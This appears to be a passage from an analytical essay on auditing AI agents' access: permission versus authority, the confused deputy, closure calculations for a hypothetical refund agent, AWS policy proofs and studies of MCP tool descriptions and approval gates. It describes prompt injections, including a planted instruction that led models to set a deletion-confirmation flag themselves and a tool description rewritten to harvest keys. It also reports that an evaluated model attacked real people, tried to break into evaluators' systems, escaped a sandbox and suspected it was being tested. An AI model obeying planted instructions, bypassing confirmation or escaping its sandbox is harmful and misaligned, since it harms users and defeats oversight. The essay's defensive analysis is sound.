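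Miller and Shapiro adapted the distinction from Bishop and Snyder's *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979). Bishop and Snyder thought that formal models of computer protection paid too much attention to the movement of access rights and too little to the movement of information. Even if a model showed that a user could never obtain the right to read a file, the user might still learn what was in it. They called acquisition de jure when a user gets information by using direct authority within the system, and de facto when the user gets it by any means, usually with somebody's help. For instance, Baker can't read Charlie's file, but both can use a shared mailbox, so Charlie can copy the file into the mailbox for Baker to read. A third user, Abel, has the right to take over Baker's access rights, so Abel can take the right to read the mailbox and see the contents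 of Charlie's file too, though Charlie may have believed that only Baker would. A list of Abel's permissions at the start would have included Abel's own file and a right over Baker, but not the mailbox or anything of Charlie's.

This matters for directness, because an effect that passes from an agent through three other programs and no person is still direct. If the first premise is only about permission, it is true almost by definition. To support a measure of directness, it has to hold for authority as well, at least for the authority that runs through software. (Effects that run through people raise separate problems.)

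How much permission a program needs depends on how it receives its instructions. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that both copy one file to another. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, cp receives two names as text and opens the files itself. Since the user might name any files, cp has to run with permission to read and write everything the user can. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command line opens the two files and passes the open files to cat. So cat could do this job with access to only those two files, although ordinary Unix systems still give it the user's full access.

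Most AI agents work like cp. A person describes a task in words, and the agent works out which files, accounts and addresses the words refer to, so the developer tends to give it access to everything the person might mention. This is why the shop's refund agent can look up all customers. The shop could copy cat's method by having ordinary software open the record of the customer who wrote in and pass only that record to the agent. The agent could still answer the email, and its inventory entry would shrink from "all customers" to "one customer at a time".

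### A reliable "no" and a "maybe"

Whether Bob will ever get the contents of the file depends on how every program between Bob and the file behaves, which nobody can predict in general. Miller and Shapiro point out that people can still calculate a bound. One way is to look only at the permissions and assume that every program will pass on whatever it can. Each permission is drawn as an arrow, and the analyst checks whether any chain of arrows connects the file to Bob. If no chain exists, Bob cannot get the contents whatever the programs do, but a chain shows only that he might.

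We can tighten the bound by also considering what people know about how some of the programs behave. Suppose someone has read Alice's code and confirmed that it only ever sends Bob the number of lines in the file. From the permissions alone, Bob might be able to get the text through Alice, but now we know he can't.

Much of the appeal of a permission inventory is that it supports the looser calculation, in which a "no" doesn't depend on whether the model is honest or behaved well in a test. But useful programs are usually connected to many others, so the answer is often "maybe". Miller and Shapiro criticize three decades of formal security research for relying on this calculation alone, because it treats every program as hostile, including the ones that programmers wrote to enforce security.

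For AI agents, a mixture of the two seems sensible. The payment company's software, which refuses a refund above $200, is short and predictable enough for someone to examine, but the language model isn't. When the shop calculates its worst-case loss from refunds, it assumes that the model may do anything and that the payment software does exactly what it should. The result is already a bound of the tighter kind, and it is only as reliable as the shop's knowledge of the payment software.

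Both calculations leave out covert channels, where programs signal through side effects such as timing. The two calculations also apply to different moments. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions that separate what a program has now from what it may have eventually. An inventory normally describes the current state, but a regulator would care about the eventual one, which depends on how permissions can change.

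### Whether a right can leak

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether anyone can tell in advance if a right will spread to somebody who shouldn't have it. They modeled a computer's protection as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, subjects or objects. For example, one command lets a file's owner give somebody else the right to read it. A right leaks if some sequence of commands can put it into a cell that didn't already contain it.

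They proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every set of commands and every starting table. They used the table to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Subjects stand for the cells of the machine's tape, with each one owning the next, and rights record the symbol in each cell, the position of the machine's head and its current state. The commands carry out the machine's moves. A certain right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, and mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state. Applying the same method to a universal machine, which can run any other, gives a single fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can answer the question for every starting table.

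This result shows that somebody can design rules for changing permissions under which the question has no general answer, which Miller and Shapiro call "depressingly easy" to do. They write that people often misread the result as applying to every real system, which would mean that a calculation based on an inventory could never give a reliable "no". They cite at least three protection systems for which researchers have shown that the question can be decided. Harrison and colleagues had tried to prevent this misreading. They wrote that the result should not discourage people who verify operating systems, who would just have to work on restricted or individual cases.

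Their paper includes one such case, in which every command performs a single operation. The shortest sequence leading to a leak then has at most *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 steps, where *g* is the number of kinds of right and *s* and *o* are the numbers of subjects and objects at the start. With four kinds of right, two subjects and four objects, the limit is 4 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 61 steps, so a computer can settle the question by a finite search. Harrison and colleagues considered this case too restricted to describe interesting systems. But the textbook chapter *Foundational Results* reports that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in which deciding safety takes time proportional to the size of the system. Bishop and Snyder's test for de facto transfers is equally fast.

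Harrison and colleagues also found that an algorithm can always answer the question if no command can create new subjects or objects, though it may take impractically long. This gives anyone who wants a dependable bound on what an AI agent can do a reason to ask whether it can create accounts, issue new keys or start other agents.

In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) make an argument that resembles the misreading. They prove that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether the agent will stay within a fixed set of permissions on any input. They imagine an agent told to simulate an arbitrary Turing machine and delete the computer's files if and only if the machine halts. Predicting the deletion would require predicting whether the machine halts. From this and similar results, they conclude that static access control cannot govern agents.

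The proof is about predicting what an agent will do, but a bound on what it can do doesn't require prediction. If the imagined agent has no credential that lets it delete files, the computer will refuse a deletion request whether or not the machine in the proof halts. A more practical observation in the paper is harder to answer. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarize meeting notes or to extract password reset links, depending on what it has just read, and the same inventory entry covers both uses.

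### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an early case of a program using legitimate access for the wrong purpose. A company that sold computer time let customers run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The company had also given the compiler permission to write in the directory where it recorded usage statistics, which also held the company's billing file. When one customer named the billing file to receive the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the bills.

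The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and it was acting on the customer's behalf. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and could not indicate which it was using for a given action. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro define a deputy as a program that must manage authority from multiple sources, and a confused deputy as one that someone has manipulated into misusing its authority.

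Hardy notes that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when the company gave the compiler permission to write in the directory. To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. A new permission can change what an old tool can do, so someone who updates an inventory by adding a row, without rechecking the other rows, will miss the change.

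The refund agent is a deputy too, since it uses the shop's payment key and reads text from customers. If a customer's email contains a prompt injection and the agent follows it, someone with no permission on the payment account can get a refund. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, everyone who can write to the support mailbox may have authority over everything the agent can do. So the agent's inventory is also a rough list of what strangers might do through the agent.

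An agent can also get other programs to act for it. Suppose the shop has a service that publishes whatever it finds in a certain folder to the live website. An agent that can write to the folder can change the website without a credential for the site. The entry "may write to one folder" would accurately describe the agent's permission but omit its authority to change the website.

Hardy's remedy is to make each request carry the access it needs. The customer would give the compiler access to an output file instead of a file name, and couldn't give it access to the billing file without having that access. Similarly, the shop could give its agent a key for each email that allows a refund only on that customer's order. A fraudster could still get an undeserved refund by email, but the email couldn't send money to anyone else or empty the account.

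### Computing an agent's reach

A chain of arrows works well when each step needs only one thing, but an agent's actions often need several at once. For example, getting into an account can require both a token and a way to send a request, such as a command line. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) handles this with combination rules, in which a set of inputs together enables one or more results.

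An agent's reach is then the closure of its access under these rules. If *A* is the set of things the agent starts with, the closure cl(*A*) is the smallest set that contains *A* and also contains the results of every rule whose inputs are all in the set. It can be built up in rounds:

- *C*₀ = *A*
- *C*ᵢ₊₁ = *C*ᵢ together with the results of every rule whose inputs all lie in *C*ᵢ

The calculation ends when a round adds nothing, which takes at most as many rounds as there are capabilities.

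The refund agent can serve as an example, with one addition to the inventory given earlier. A developer has left a deployment token, which allows its holder to publish changes to the shop's website, in a file inside the agent's container. The payment company enforces the limits of $200 per refund and $5,000 per day, but it lets the website's administration software change them. Four rules describe how these things combine:

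| Rule | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up customer records; send email | Disclose records to outsiders |
| 2 | Run code; deployment token | Change the live site |
| 3 | Change the live site | Raise the refund limit |
| 4 | Raise the refund limit; issue refunds | Make refunds above the cap |

In round 1, the agent has all the inputs for rules 1 and 2, so its reach grows to include disclosing records and changing the live site. Changing the live site is the input for rule 3, so round 2 adds raising the refund limit. Round 3 adds refunds above the cap. Round 4 adds nothing, so the calculation stops.

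The most the agent could lose through refunds used to be $35,000 a week. Now it is whatever the payment account can pay out, even though the payment company still enforces its limits and the refund tool hasn't changed. If the developer deletes the token, rule 2 lacks an input, rules 3 and 4 never apply, and the only remaining risk is the disclosure of records.

If the inventory had left out the token, the auditor would have calculated the $35,000 correctly from the listed entries, but the figure would have been wrong by an amount that the inventory gave no way to estimate. One missing entry can void the whole bound, because every "no" in the calculation assumes that the list of what the agent has is complete. An extra entry does much less harm, because adding to the starting set can never make the closure smaller. An auditor who is unsure whether the agent can read the token should therefore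 include it and accept that the calculated reach may be too large.

Spera uses a faster method than checking every rule in every round. Each rule gets a counter that starts at its number of inputs, and everything the agent starts with goes on a worklist. The algorithm takes one item off the worklist and lowers the counter of every rule that needs it. When a counter reaches zero, the algorithm adds any new results of that rule to the agent's reach and to the worklist. It repeats this until the worklist is empty. Rule 4's counter, for example, starts at 2, drops to 1 when the algorithm processes the refund tool, and to 0 when it processes the raised limit.

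The work grows in proportion to *n* + *mk*, where *n* is the number of capabilities, *m* the number of rules and *k* the largest number of inputs to a rule. The refund agent starts with six capabilities and gains four, and it has four rules with at most two inputs each, so the total is 10 + 4 × 2 = 18. An ordinary computer could handle an inventory with many thousands of entries.

The calculation also helps an auditor decide what to remove. A minimal unsafe set is a set of capabilities that leads to a forbidden result but would stop doing so if it lost any one member. For refunds above the cap, the minimal unsafe set is running code, the token and the refund tool, so removing any one of the three prevents those refunds. An auditor can recognize such a set by computing its closure once, then again with each member left out in turn, and each computation is fast. Spera therefore seems to be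 mistaken in classifying this problem as coNP-complete, which would probably make it impractical for long inventories. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can still take very long, since there may be an enormous number of them.

### Two harmless sets that are harmful together

Spera proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their combination is not. The proof needs only three capabilities and one rule. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ together enable *f*, where *f* is forbidden. An agent with only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ can't reach *f*, but an agent with both can. This can't happen if every rule has a single input, because anything the combined set can reach is then reachable from one of the two sets alone.

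Suppose the shop splits its agent in two to keep it from disclosing records. One agent looks up records and can't contact anyone outside the shop. The other sends email and has no access to records. An auditor examining each agent separately would find that neither can disclose records. But if the first agent can pass text to the second, the pair can disclose everything the original agent could. Auditors therefore have to combine the inventories of agents that can communicate when calculating what those agents can do.

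Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new. Logicians have known since the 1970s that rules with several conditions behave this way, and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine privileges. The main novelty Spera claims is the application to AI agents, including a method for listing what an agent can safely acquire next.

Spera measured how common joint dependencies are in 900 recorded runs in which agents used several tools, taken from the public benchmarks ToolBench and TaskBench. In 42.6% of the runs, at least one step needed several capabilities at once (47.4% for ToolBench and 36.5% for TaskBench). An automated rule identified the dependencies in the ToolBench runs. Two people who checked a tenth of those runs by hand agreed well with each other (a kappa of 0.81), but Spera acknowledges that the rule might systematically count too many or too few dependencies.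 One team processed both benchmarks, and the results of a planned replication on two more were still pending when the paper appeared.

These are also dependencies in ordinary tasks. In Spera's travel example, an agent needs a user's profile, a flight search and a hotel search before it can find the best price. The 42.6% figure suggests that somebody who checks an agent's tools one at a time will overlook much of what the agent does in its normal work, though it doesn't measure how often a combination does harm.

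### Who supplies the rules

The closure of the refund agent's access was easy to compute because the rules were given. In practice, somebody has to know that the shop's website can change the refund limit, and no tool description would mention it. Bishop and Snyder had the same difficulty with a much simpler subject. They wrote four rules for how information can pass between users through files and other users, and acknowledged that some real systems might have transfers the rules don't capture.

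Spera extracts dependencies from records of past runs, but lists the number of runs needed to learn the rules reliably as an open problem. Records of normal work will also contain few of the combinations that most worry an auditor, since a harmful combination may occur for the first time when it causes an accident. PocketOS could have studied its agent's earlier runs closely without learning that a token for managing domains could also be used to delete the database.

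The four rules for the refund agent are incomplete too. The agent's container can connect to any address on the internet, so the agent could look up customer records and run code that sends them to a stranger's server. A fifth rule is therefore needed, stating that looking up records and running code together allow disclosure. An auditor with only the first four rules might recommend removing the email tool and wrongly conclude that the agent could no longer disclose anything. Nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake. A missing rule does the same damage as a missing credential. A false rule is a smaller problem, because it produces an unnecessary "maybe" that somebody can investigate.

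No single party is well placed to write all the rules. The company that makes a tool knows what the tool does but not what other tools an agent will have. The company that runs the agent knows which tools it has, but may not know how each outside service treats its credentials. It would be reasonable for services to publish exactly what each credential allows, and for the company that runs the agent to add the rules for how its own systems connect. If nobody has established what a credential allows, it is safest to assume that it allows everything the service offers.

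Even with a complete inventory and complete rules, access only sets an upper limit on what an agent can bring about without a person, so "fixes" is too strong a word for the first premise. The closure includes every combination, but a weak model might never work out that the token in its container opens the live site. Having only an upper limit is partly an advantage, because the limit doesn't have to change when the company switches to a more capable model, whereas the results of a behavioral test might.

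This advantage holds only if the software enforcing the limits works as its designers intended, which all of these calculations assume. If a model can find a flaw in the container or in the payment company's system, that flaw is in effect an extra permission that nobody wrote down. The more capable the model, the less an auditor can rely on complicated software to block an action, and the more valuable it is that no credential for that action exists at all.

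### When reach becomes nearly total

Running code is an input to two of the refund agent's five rules, and would be an input to many more if the container held more credentials. A narrow tool uses one credential in one way. The refund tool can only issue refunds, even if the payment key would allow more. With a command line, an agent can use every credential it can read for anything that credential permits, and it can pass the results of one action to the next, so its reach becomes nearly total. The same situation arises with cp, which runs with all of its user's access because nobody can say in advance which part of that access a task will need.

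General-purpose tools like this made up about half of the downloads that Stein counted, so the problem isn't confined to unusual agents. Removing specific tools does little to help. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) inventoried one coding agent's tools and found that the agent could still produce many kinds of effect through the command line after every other tool for them was removed.

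It helps to remove credentials, restrict the network or replace the general tool with a narrow one. If the refund agent runs code only to add up refund totals, the shop could give it a calculator instead. That would block the route to the live site even if the token stayed in place. It would also protect against undiscovered tokens in the container, provided no other tool could read and use them. Deleting the known token protects only against that token. An auditor who doubts that an inventory is complete therefore has a strong reason to look at the general-purpose tools first.

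Being able to start other agents can extend an agent's reach just as much. If each new agent has the same tools and credentials as the one that started it, the possible effects stay the same, though each may happen more often. But if the first agent can pick tools for the new ones from a company-wide catalog, its reach is the closure of the whole catalog. If the new agents run on other computers, their reach also includes whatever the credentials on those computers allow. Each new agent may be able to start more, and because of the theorem about combined sets, an auditor can't clear them one by one.

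A company can keep the calculation manageable by fixing in advance the maximum set of tools and credentials that any agent may have, no matter how many steps removed it is from the first agent. The auditor then computes the closure of that set once, and the result covers every agent the rule allows. Without this limit, the auditor should record in the inventory that the agent may be able to do anything the company's own accounts can do.

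## Whether access is easier to verify than behavior

An agent's calculated reach is only as accurate as the inventory behind it, so someone has to check the inventory. The case for inventories depends on this being easier than checking how the agent behaves. It is clearly easier for some entries, because a computer can prove them correct. Other entries take about as much investigation as behavior does, and a typical inventory contains both kinds.

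### Proving that a service will refuse a request

Companies that rent computers and storage from Amazon Web Services (AWS) control access with policies, which are short texts stating who may do what to which resource. AWS refuses a request unless some statement in the policy allows it and none denies it. A policy is finite and has a precise meaning, but it covers too many possible requests to test one by one.

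Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe Zelkova, Amazon's tool for reasoning about all those requests at once. It translates a policy into a logical formula and gives the formula to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. Their example is a university course. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. If *p* is whoever makes the request and *r* is the file, the policies become:

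- X: (*p* = students ∧ *r* = exam) ∨ (*p* = assistants ∧ (*r* = exam ∨ *r* = answers))
- Y: *r* is in the course folder ∧ ¬(*p* = students ∧ *r* = answers)

Zelkova then checks whether X implies Y by looking for a request that X allows and Y doesn't. There is none, so X is at most as permissive as Y. When it checks whether Y implies X, the solver finds a counterexample, such as a stranger reading the class roster. Whoever wrote Y probably didn't intend to allow that, but Y's exception covers only students.

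An auditor can use the same method on an agent. The auditor writes the intended limit as a policy, for example that the agent may only read files in one folder, and checks whether the agent's actual policy allows anything more. The result is either a proof that no possible request can exceed the limit or an example of a request that does. Like any bound on access, the proof holds regardless of what the language model outputs. Wildcards in the policies make the problem very hard in theory, but Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova resolves 99% of real queries in under 160 milliseconds. If the solver runs out of time while checking whether some storage is open to the public, AWS treats the storage as public.

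A proof about a single policy can still give the wrong answer about access. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni et al., 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace in one company's account and a store of photos in another's. The policy on the photos grants access to Ace's account but doesn't mention Ace, so it doesn't give Ace access by itself. A policy in Ace's account lets Ace read the photos, but it isn't enough by itself either, because the photos belong to the other company. Together, the two policies give Ace access, because the owner of the photos has delegated the decision to Ace's account. An auditor who checked each policy separately, and counted a request as allowed only if both checks allowed it, would wrongly conclude that Ace had no access.

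Amazon's newer tool therefore models how the policies combine. In this example, AWS grants the request if no policy denies it, Ace's own policy allows it, and the policy on the photos allows either Ace or Ace's account. Barnett and colleagues tested the full model on about 1,500 generated combinations of policies and requests, and it matched Amazon's real authorization software on every one. A program they wrote to follow Amazon's public documentation missed two edge cases, which led Amazon to correct the documentation. An auditor relying on the documentation could have made the same mistakes. Because the real software is closed source, outsiders largely have to trust Amazon that the model matches it.

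Outsiders can still build such checks. *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification* (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, 2023) describes one that Stedi, a software company, built on Microsoft's solver to help show that its own and its employees' accounts can never reach customer data.

All these proofs apply only within the service. If the online shop's refund agent ran on AWS under its own role, the shop could prove that the role can't change the website. But the proof wouldn't cover the deployment token in the agent's container, because AWS would treat a request made with that token as coming from a different identity. It wouldn't cover the payment company either.

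### What behavioral tests cost and miss

Testing a capable agent realistically can be dangerous, while reading a policy carries no such risk because nothing runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave agents internet access in a hacking evaluation so they would have a real attacker's tools. In a few runs, the agents used it to act against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute responded by pausing its riskiest hacking evaluations, tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests. It reported the incident in August and could resume most evaluation work only around the start of October.

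Tests also cover only a sample of what an agent might do. If an agent completes *n* independent test runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level (the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05). After 1,000 clean runs, the agent might still fail 0.3% of the time, or 30 times a day if it handles 10,000 tasks a day. This estimate assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the evaluator notices every failure. AISI, for example, used an automated monitor to count attempts to cheat in its evaluations and described the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some.

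The model may also suspect that it is being tested. In the results behind AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

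Suspicion of this kind makes good results hard to interpret. The hacking incident involved an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, and newer models have behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated.

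Bad results are easier to interpret than good ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation. That seems right, but it doesn't help evaluators interpret good behavior from a model that suspects a test.

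Results for one model may not carry over to the next. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

### Reading the code of ten applications

Few agents operate entirely under policies that a solver can read, so an auditor often has to look at the agent's own code. Cihon and colleagues tried this on ten applications that developers had built with AutoGen. They took the five most popular projects that depend on the framework and added five that they considered significant, such as AutoGen Studio, a platform on which users build agents of their own. Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes, then agreed on a consensus score. For each attribute they looked for particular settings in the code:

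| Attribute | What they looked for | Lower | Middle | Higher | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | `code_execution_config` | Off | Off, but the instructions tell the agent to execute functions | Not switched off | 0.30 |
| Environment | `use_docker`, `browser_config` | Container on, browser not configured | Container on, browser configured | Container off | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Maximum rounds or automatic replies | One at most | More than one | No maximum | 0.67 |
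| Human in the loop | `human_input_mode` | Always | At the end, or mixed | Never | 0.65 |
| Observability | Logs and displays | Display for users | Logs, caching or tracing | None | 0.47 |

Across all five attributes the raters reached a kappa of 0.64, or substantial agreement. They agreed least on actions, the attribute closest to a tool inventory. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers can write their own tools or bring in frameworks other than AutoGen, and a search for AutoGen's settings doesn't find those. The environment raised a similar problem, because an application in a container may still get wider access by calling other systems.

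The low score may partly be an artifact of how kappa is calculated. Kappa is (*P* − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *P* is the share of cases in which raters agree and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. On actions, eight applications ended up as higher and two as middle. If the individual ratings were spread the same way, chance agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that two raters agreed about 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.32 = 78% of the time. For observability, where the applications split evenly between lower and middle, the same calculation gives about 74%. So the raters may not have found actions any harder to score than observability. But the actions scale does little to distinguish between the applications, since it puts eight of the ten in its top class.

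The raters in Stein's study, who classified tools from a ready-made list, agreed more closely on a similar question (a kappa of 0.7). With only ten applications, the comparison is rough, but it suggests that finding an application's tools is harder than classifying them. This is a problem for inventories, because most of the work in making one is finding the tools.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* objects that code also doesn't show how users and agents interact. The paper describes an agent that researches the same economic question at five levels of autonomy, using the same model, tools and computer each time, so its tool list would be identical at every level. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent only helps on request. At the highest, the agent writes the whole report and the user can only switch it off.

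Two of the ten applications contain milder examples, in which one sub-agent consults a person but the sub-agents that carry out the work do not. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click. They concede that the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

The objection is strong against inferring an agent's autonomy from its code, but weaker against inferring its access, because all five versions of the research agent could reach the same websites and files. The assisted evaluations that the paper prefers also take a lot of work, since an evaluator who starts with no user involvement and adds a little at a time may need five rounds of testing to determine one agent's level of autonomy.

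### What tools declare and what they do

An auditor who can't see the code may have only the tool descriptions that servers provide. MCP lets a server attach four hints to a tool, indicating whether it only reads, whether it is destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with outside systems. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, counted how servers use these hints. In July 2026 they requested tool lists from all 9,234 remotely hosted servers in the official MCP registry, and 4,838 returned a total of 98,291 tools.

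The destructive hint, which can be true or false, was present on 65.8% of the tools. But it has no meaning for a tool that only reads, so it applied to only 12.9% of them, and 3.1% were marked as destructive. One publisher supplied 45% of all the tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Among the other publishers' tools, 47.2% had no hints.

Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so nobody knows how many really are destructive. The share is probably well above 3.1%, because Waghmare and Sufi rated 21% of the tools in their much smaller registry as irreversible. Under the MCP specification, applications should assume that a tool without hints is destructive, and an auditor should do the same.

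Longer descriptions are more informative but not always true. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers. The study's software collected the code behind each tool, including helper functions up to three steps away. It then prompted a language model to judge whether the description was consistent with the code and, separately, whether it was inconsistent, because the wording of the question influences the answer. If the two answers conflicted, the model got a third prompt to decide between them. The software found inconsistencies in 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one such tool.

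The true number is probably somewhat higher than the 1,907 tools that the software flagged. The researchers checked 200 flagged tools and 200 passed tools, and found that 8 were wrongly flagged and 5 wrongly passed. At those rates (4% and 2.5%), the software would have wrongly flagged about 76 tools and missed around 380 of the roughly 15,100 it passed. The corrected total would be roughly 2,200, though an estimate from five errors is very uncertain.

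Most of the mismatches would do little damage to an inventory. In the most common type, at 35.4%, the description listed functions the code doesn't have, which would only make the inventory overstate the agent's access. Undeclared side effects, which made up 24.8%, are more serious. One tool is described as converting PDF files locally but uploads them to an outside service. Another is described as only echoing a message but adds a secret key to its reply.

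A tool for placing orders on a financial exchange poses an even bigger problem for measuring directness. According to its description, the user must approve each order first, but the code submits the order immediately. An inventory based on the description would list an approval step that doesn't exist. Shi and colleagues note that such mismatches can be accidental, since developers sometimes change code and forget to update the description.

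Even an accurate description of a tool may not show whether the user must approve its actions, because either the server or the host (the application in which the user works) can ask for approval. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of both. From a sample of 1,000 registry projects, they estimated that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server. Of 41 popular open-source hosts and developer kits, 32 have no approval step by default.

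Yao and colleagues then paired the destructive tools from the sample with the 25 hosts that are finished applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the action would go ahead by default without enforced human approval. The figure drops to 47.5% when seven closed-source applications, which they could assess only from documentation, are included. They attribute this to servers and hosts each leaving approval to the other. One server's developers turned off its confirmation by default because they expected hosts to request it, while developer kits leave the decision to whoever builds the application.

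Declarations had almost no effect on whether hosts asked the user for confirmation. A destructive hint made no difference in 39 of the 41 hosts, which either asked anyway or ignored the hint. Confirmation on the server often fails too, because the server can ask the user only through the host. Of 168 tools that ask by default, 130 would still run if the host couldn't pass the question on, and 100 of those 130 would accept a confirmation supplied by the model.

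Models sometimes set a required confirmation flag on their own. Yao and colleagues had agents delete one note from a list that also contained a planted instruction to delete some tax records. When the server required a confirmation flag and the planted text didn't mention it, models attempted the extra deletion 169 times and succeeded 127 times by setting the flag themselves. An inventory that recorded "requires confirmation" for this tool would describe the software correctly but wrongly imply that a human had to confirm the deletion.

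These results give reason not to rely on tool descriptions, but they support reading the code. When Yao and colleagues ran seven of the hosts, all but one of the outcomes matched what they had expected from the source code. An auditor can often find out whether an approval gate exists, but has to examine the server and the host together.

Yao and colleagues also estimated that the unapproved share would fall from 60.7% to 5.4% if hosts by default asked users to approve every tool not declared read-only or non-destructive. The remaining 5.4% comes from destructive tools that are declared safe. But users of the 25 applications would also be asked to approve 82.6% of the flagged tools that turned out to be harmless, up from 32.5%.

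### Access that no list mentions

A single demonstration can prove that an agent has some kind of access, such as the ability to delete files, but proving that it lacks that access means ruling out every route to it. One of AISI's tests produced such a demonstration by accident. Somebody had misconfigured a hacking task so that it was impossible to solve, and the model tried to cheat by writing and running code on an outside internet service and using it to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. It did no damage, but the test showed that an agent with that internet access could run code on a computer AISI didn't control.

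Behavioral testing has the same asymmetry, because one bad run proves that an agent can misbehave, but no number of good runs proves that it can't. Access is sometimes easier to verify because a complete search is possible. Zelkova can search completely because the policies contain all the relevant facts, but on an ordinary computer those facts may be in any file, saved login or setting that the agent can read.

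Agents often inherit their access from a person. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) notes that many MCP servers run as ordinary programs on the user's machine, with all the permissions of the user's account. A server for looking up places on a map can then read the user's private keys, although none of its tools is meant for that. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) adds to this access the secrets stored in the machine's settings and any outside services the machine is logged in to. Its scan of the code of 222 server projects found at least one known type of security weakness in 191 of them. Automated scanners raise false alarms, so the number of exploitable servers may be lower, but a weakness of this kind can let someone use a server's inherited access for things its tools were never meant to do. An accurate credential entry for an agent that runs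 under a developer's account may have to cover everything the developer can do, which few developers could list.

Forgotten tokens are even harder to rule out. The refund agent's deployment token was in a file that nobody thought of as part of the agent. An auditor can scan files for text that looks like a key, but the scan will miss a password in an old email or a key in an unfamiliar format. It may also miss files that the agent can read only after using something else it found.

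An agent's access is usually easier to audit if its environment starts out empty. Bühler and colleagues built a system that runs each MCP server in a container with no access except what a short list, called a manifest, declares and the user approves. The server needs no changes. The auditor then only has to check the container's rules instead of searching the user's whole computer.

Someone still has to write the manifests. Bühler and colleagues spent less than $100 having language models draft them from the source code of 296 popular servers, then sent 96 drafts to the servers' developers. The developers who replied judged 80.9% of their drafts correct without changes. An error rate of nearly one in five would be alarming in an ordinary inventory, where a missing entry hides real access. When the inventory is enforced, a missing entry stops the server from doing part of its job, and somebody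 will notice. An unnecessary entry causes no visible problem, so reviewers should spend most of their time looking for those.

The container can't prevent misuse of access that the manifest allows. It enforces detailed rules only for files, network addresses and stored settings, while access to a camera or microphone is either allowed or blocked entirely. Within those limits, the manifest is a much more reliable guide to what the server can reach than the server's own description.

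### Changes after the audit

An inventory can be out of date within a week of an audit, because an agent may load its tools each time it starts, and whoever runs the server can change them between sessions or even during one. Bühler and colleagues describe a "rug pull", in which a server is harmless until the user trusts it and then changes. In their example, the description of a weather tool changes after the third call to include instructions for the agent to read a configuration file and collect the keys in it. An audit based on the first tool list would have missed those instructions.

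Ordinary updates cause the same problem without an attacker. Yao and colleagues found one mismatch between source code and live runs, in a coding agent called opencode. The source they had read included a way for servers to ask the user questions, but the release they installed did not. An auditor could easily have read the wrong version and recorded an approval route that users didn't have.

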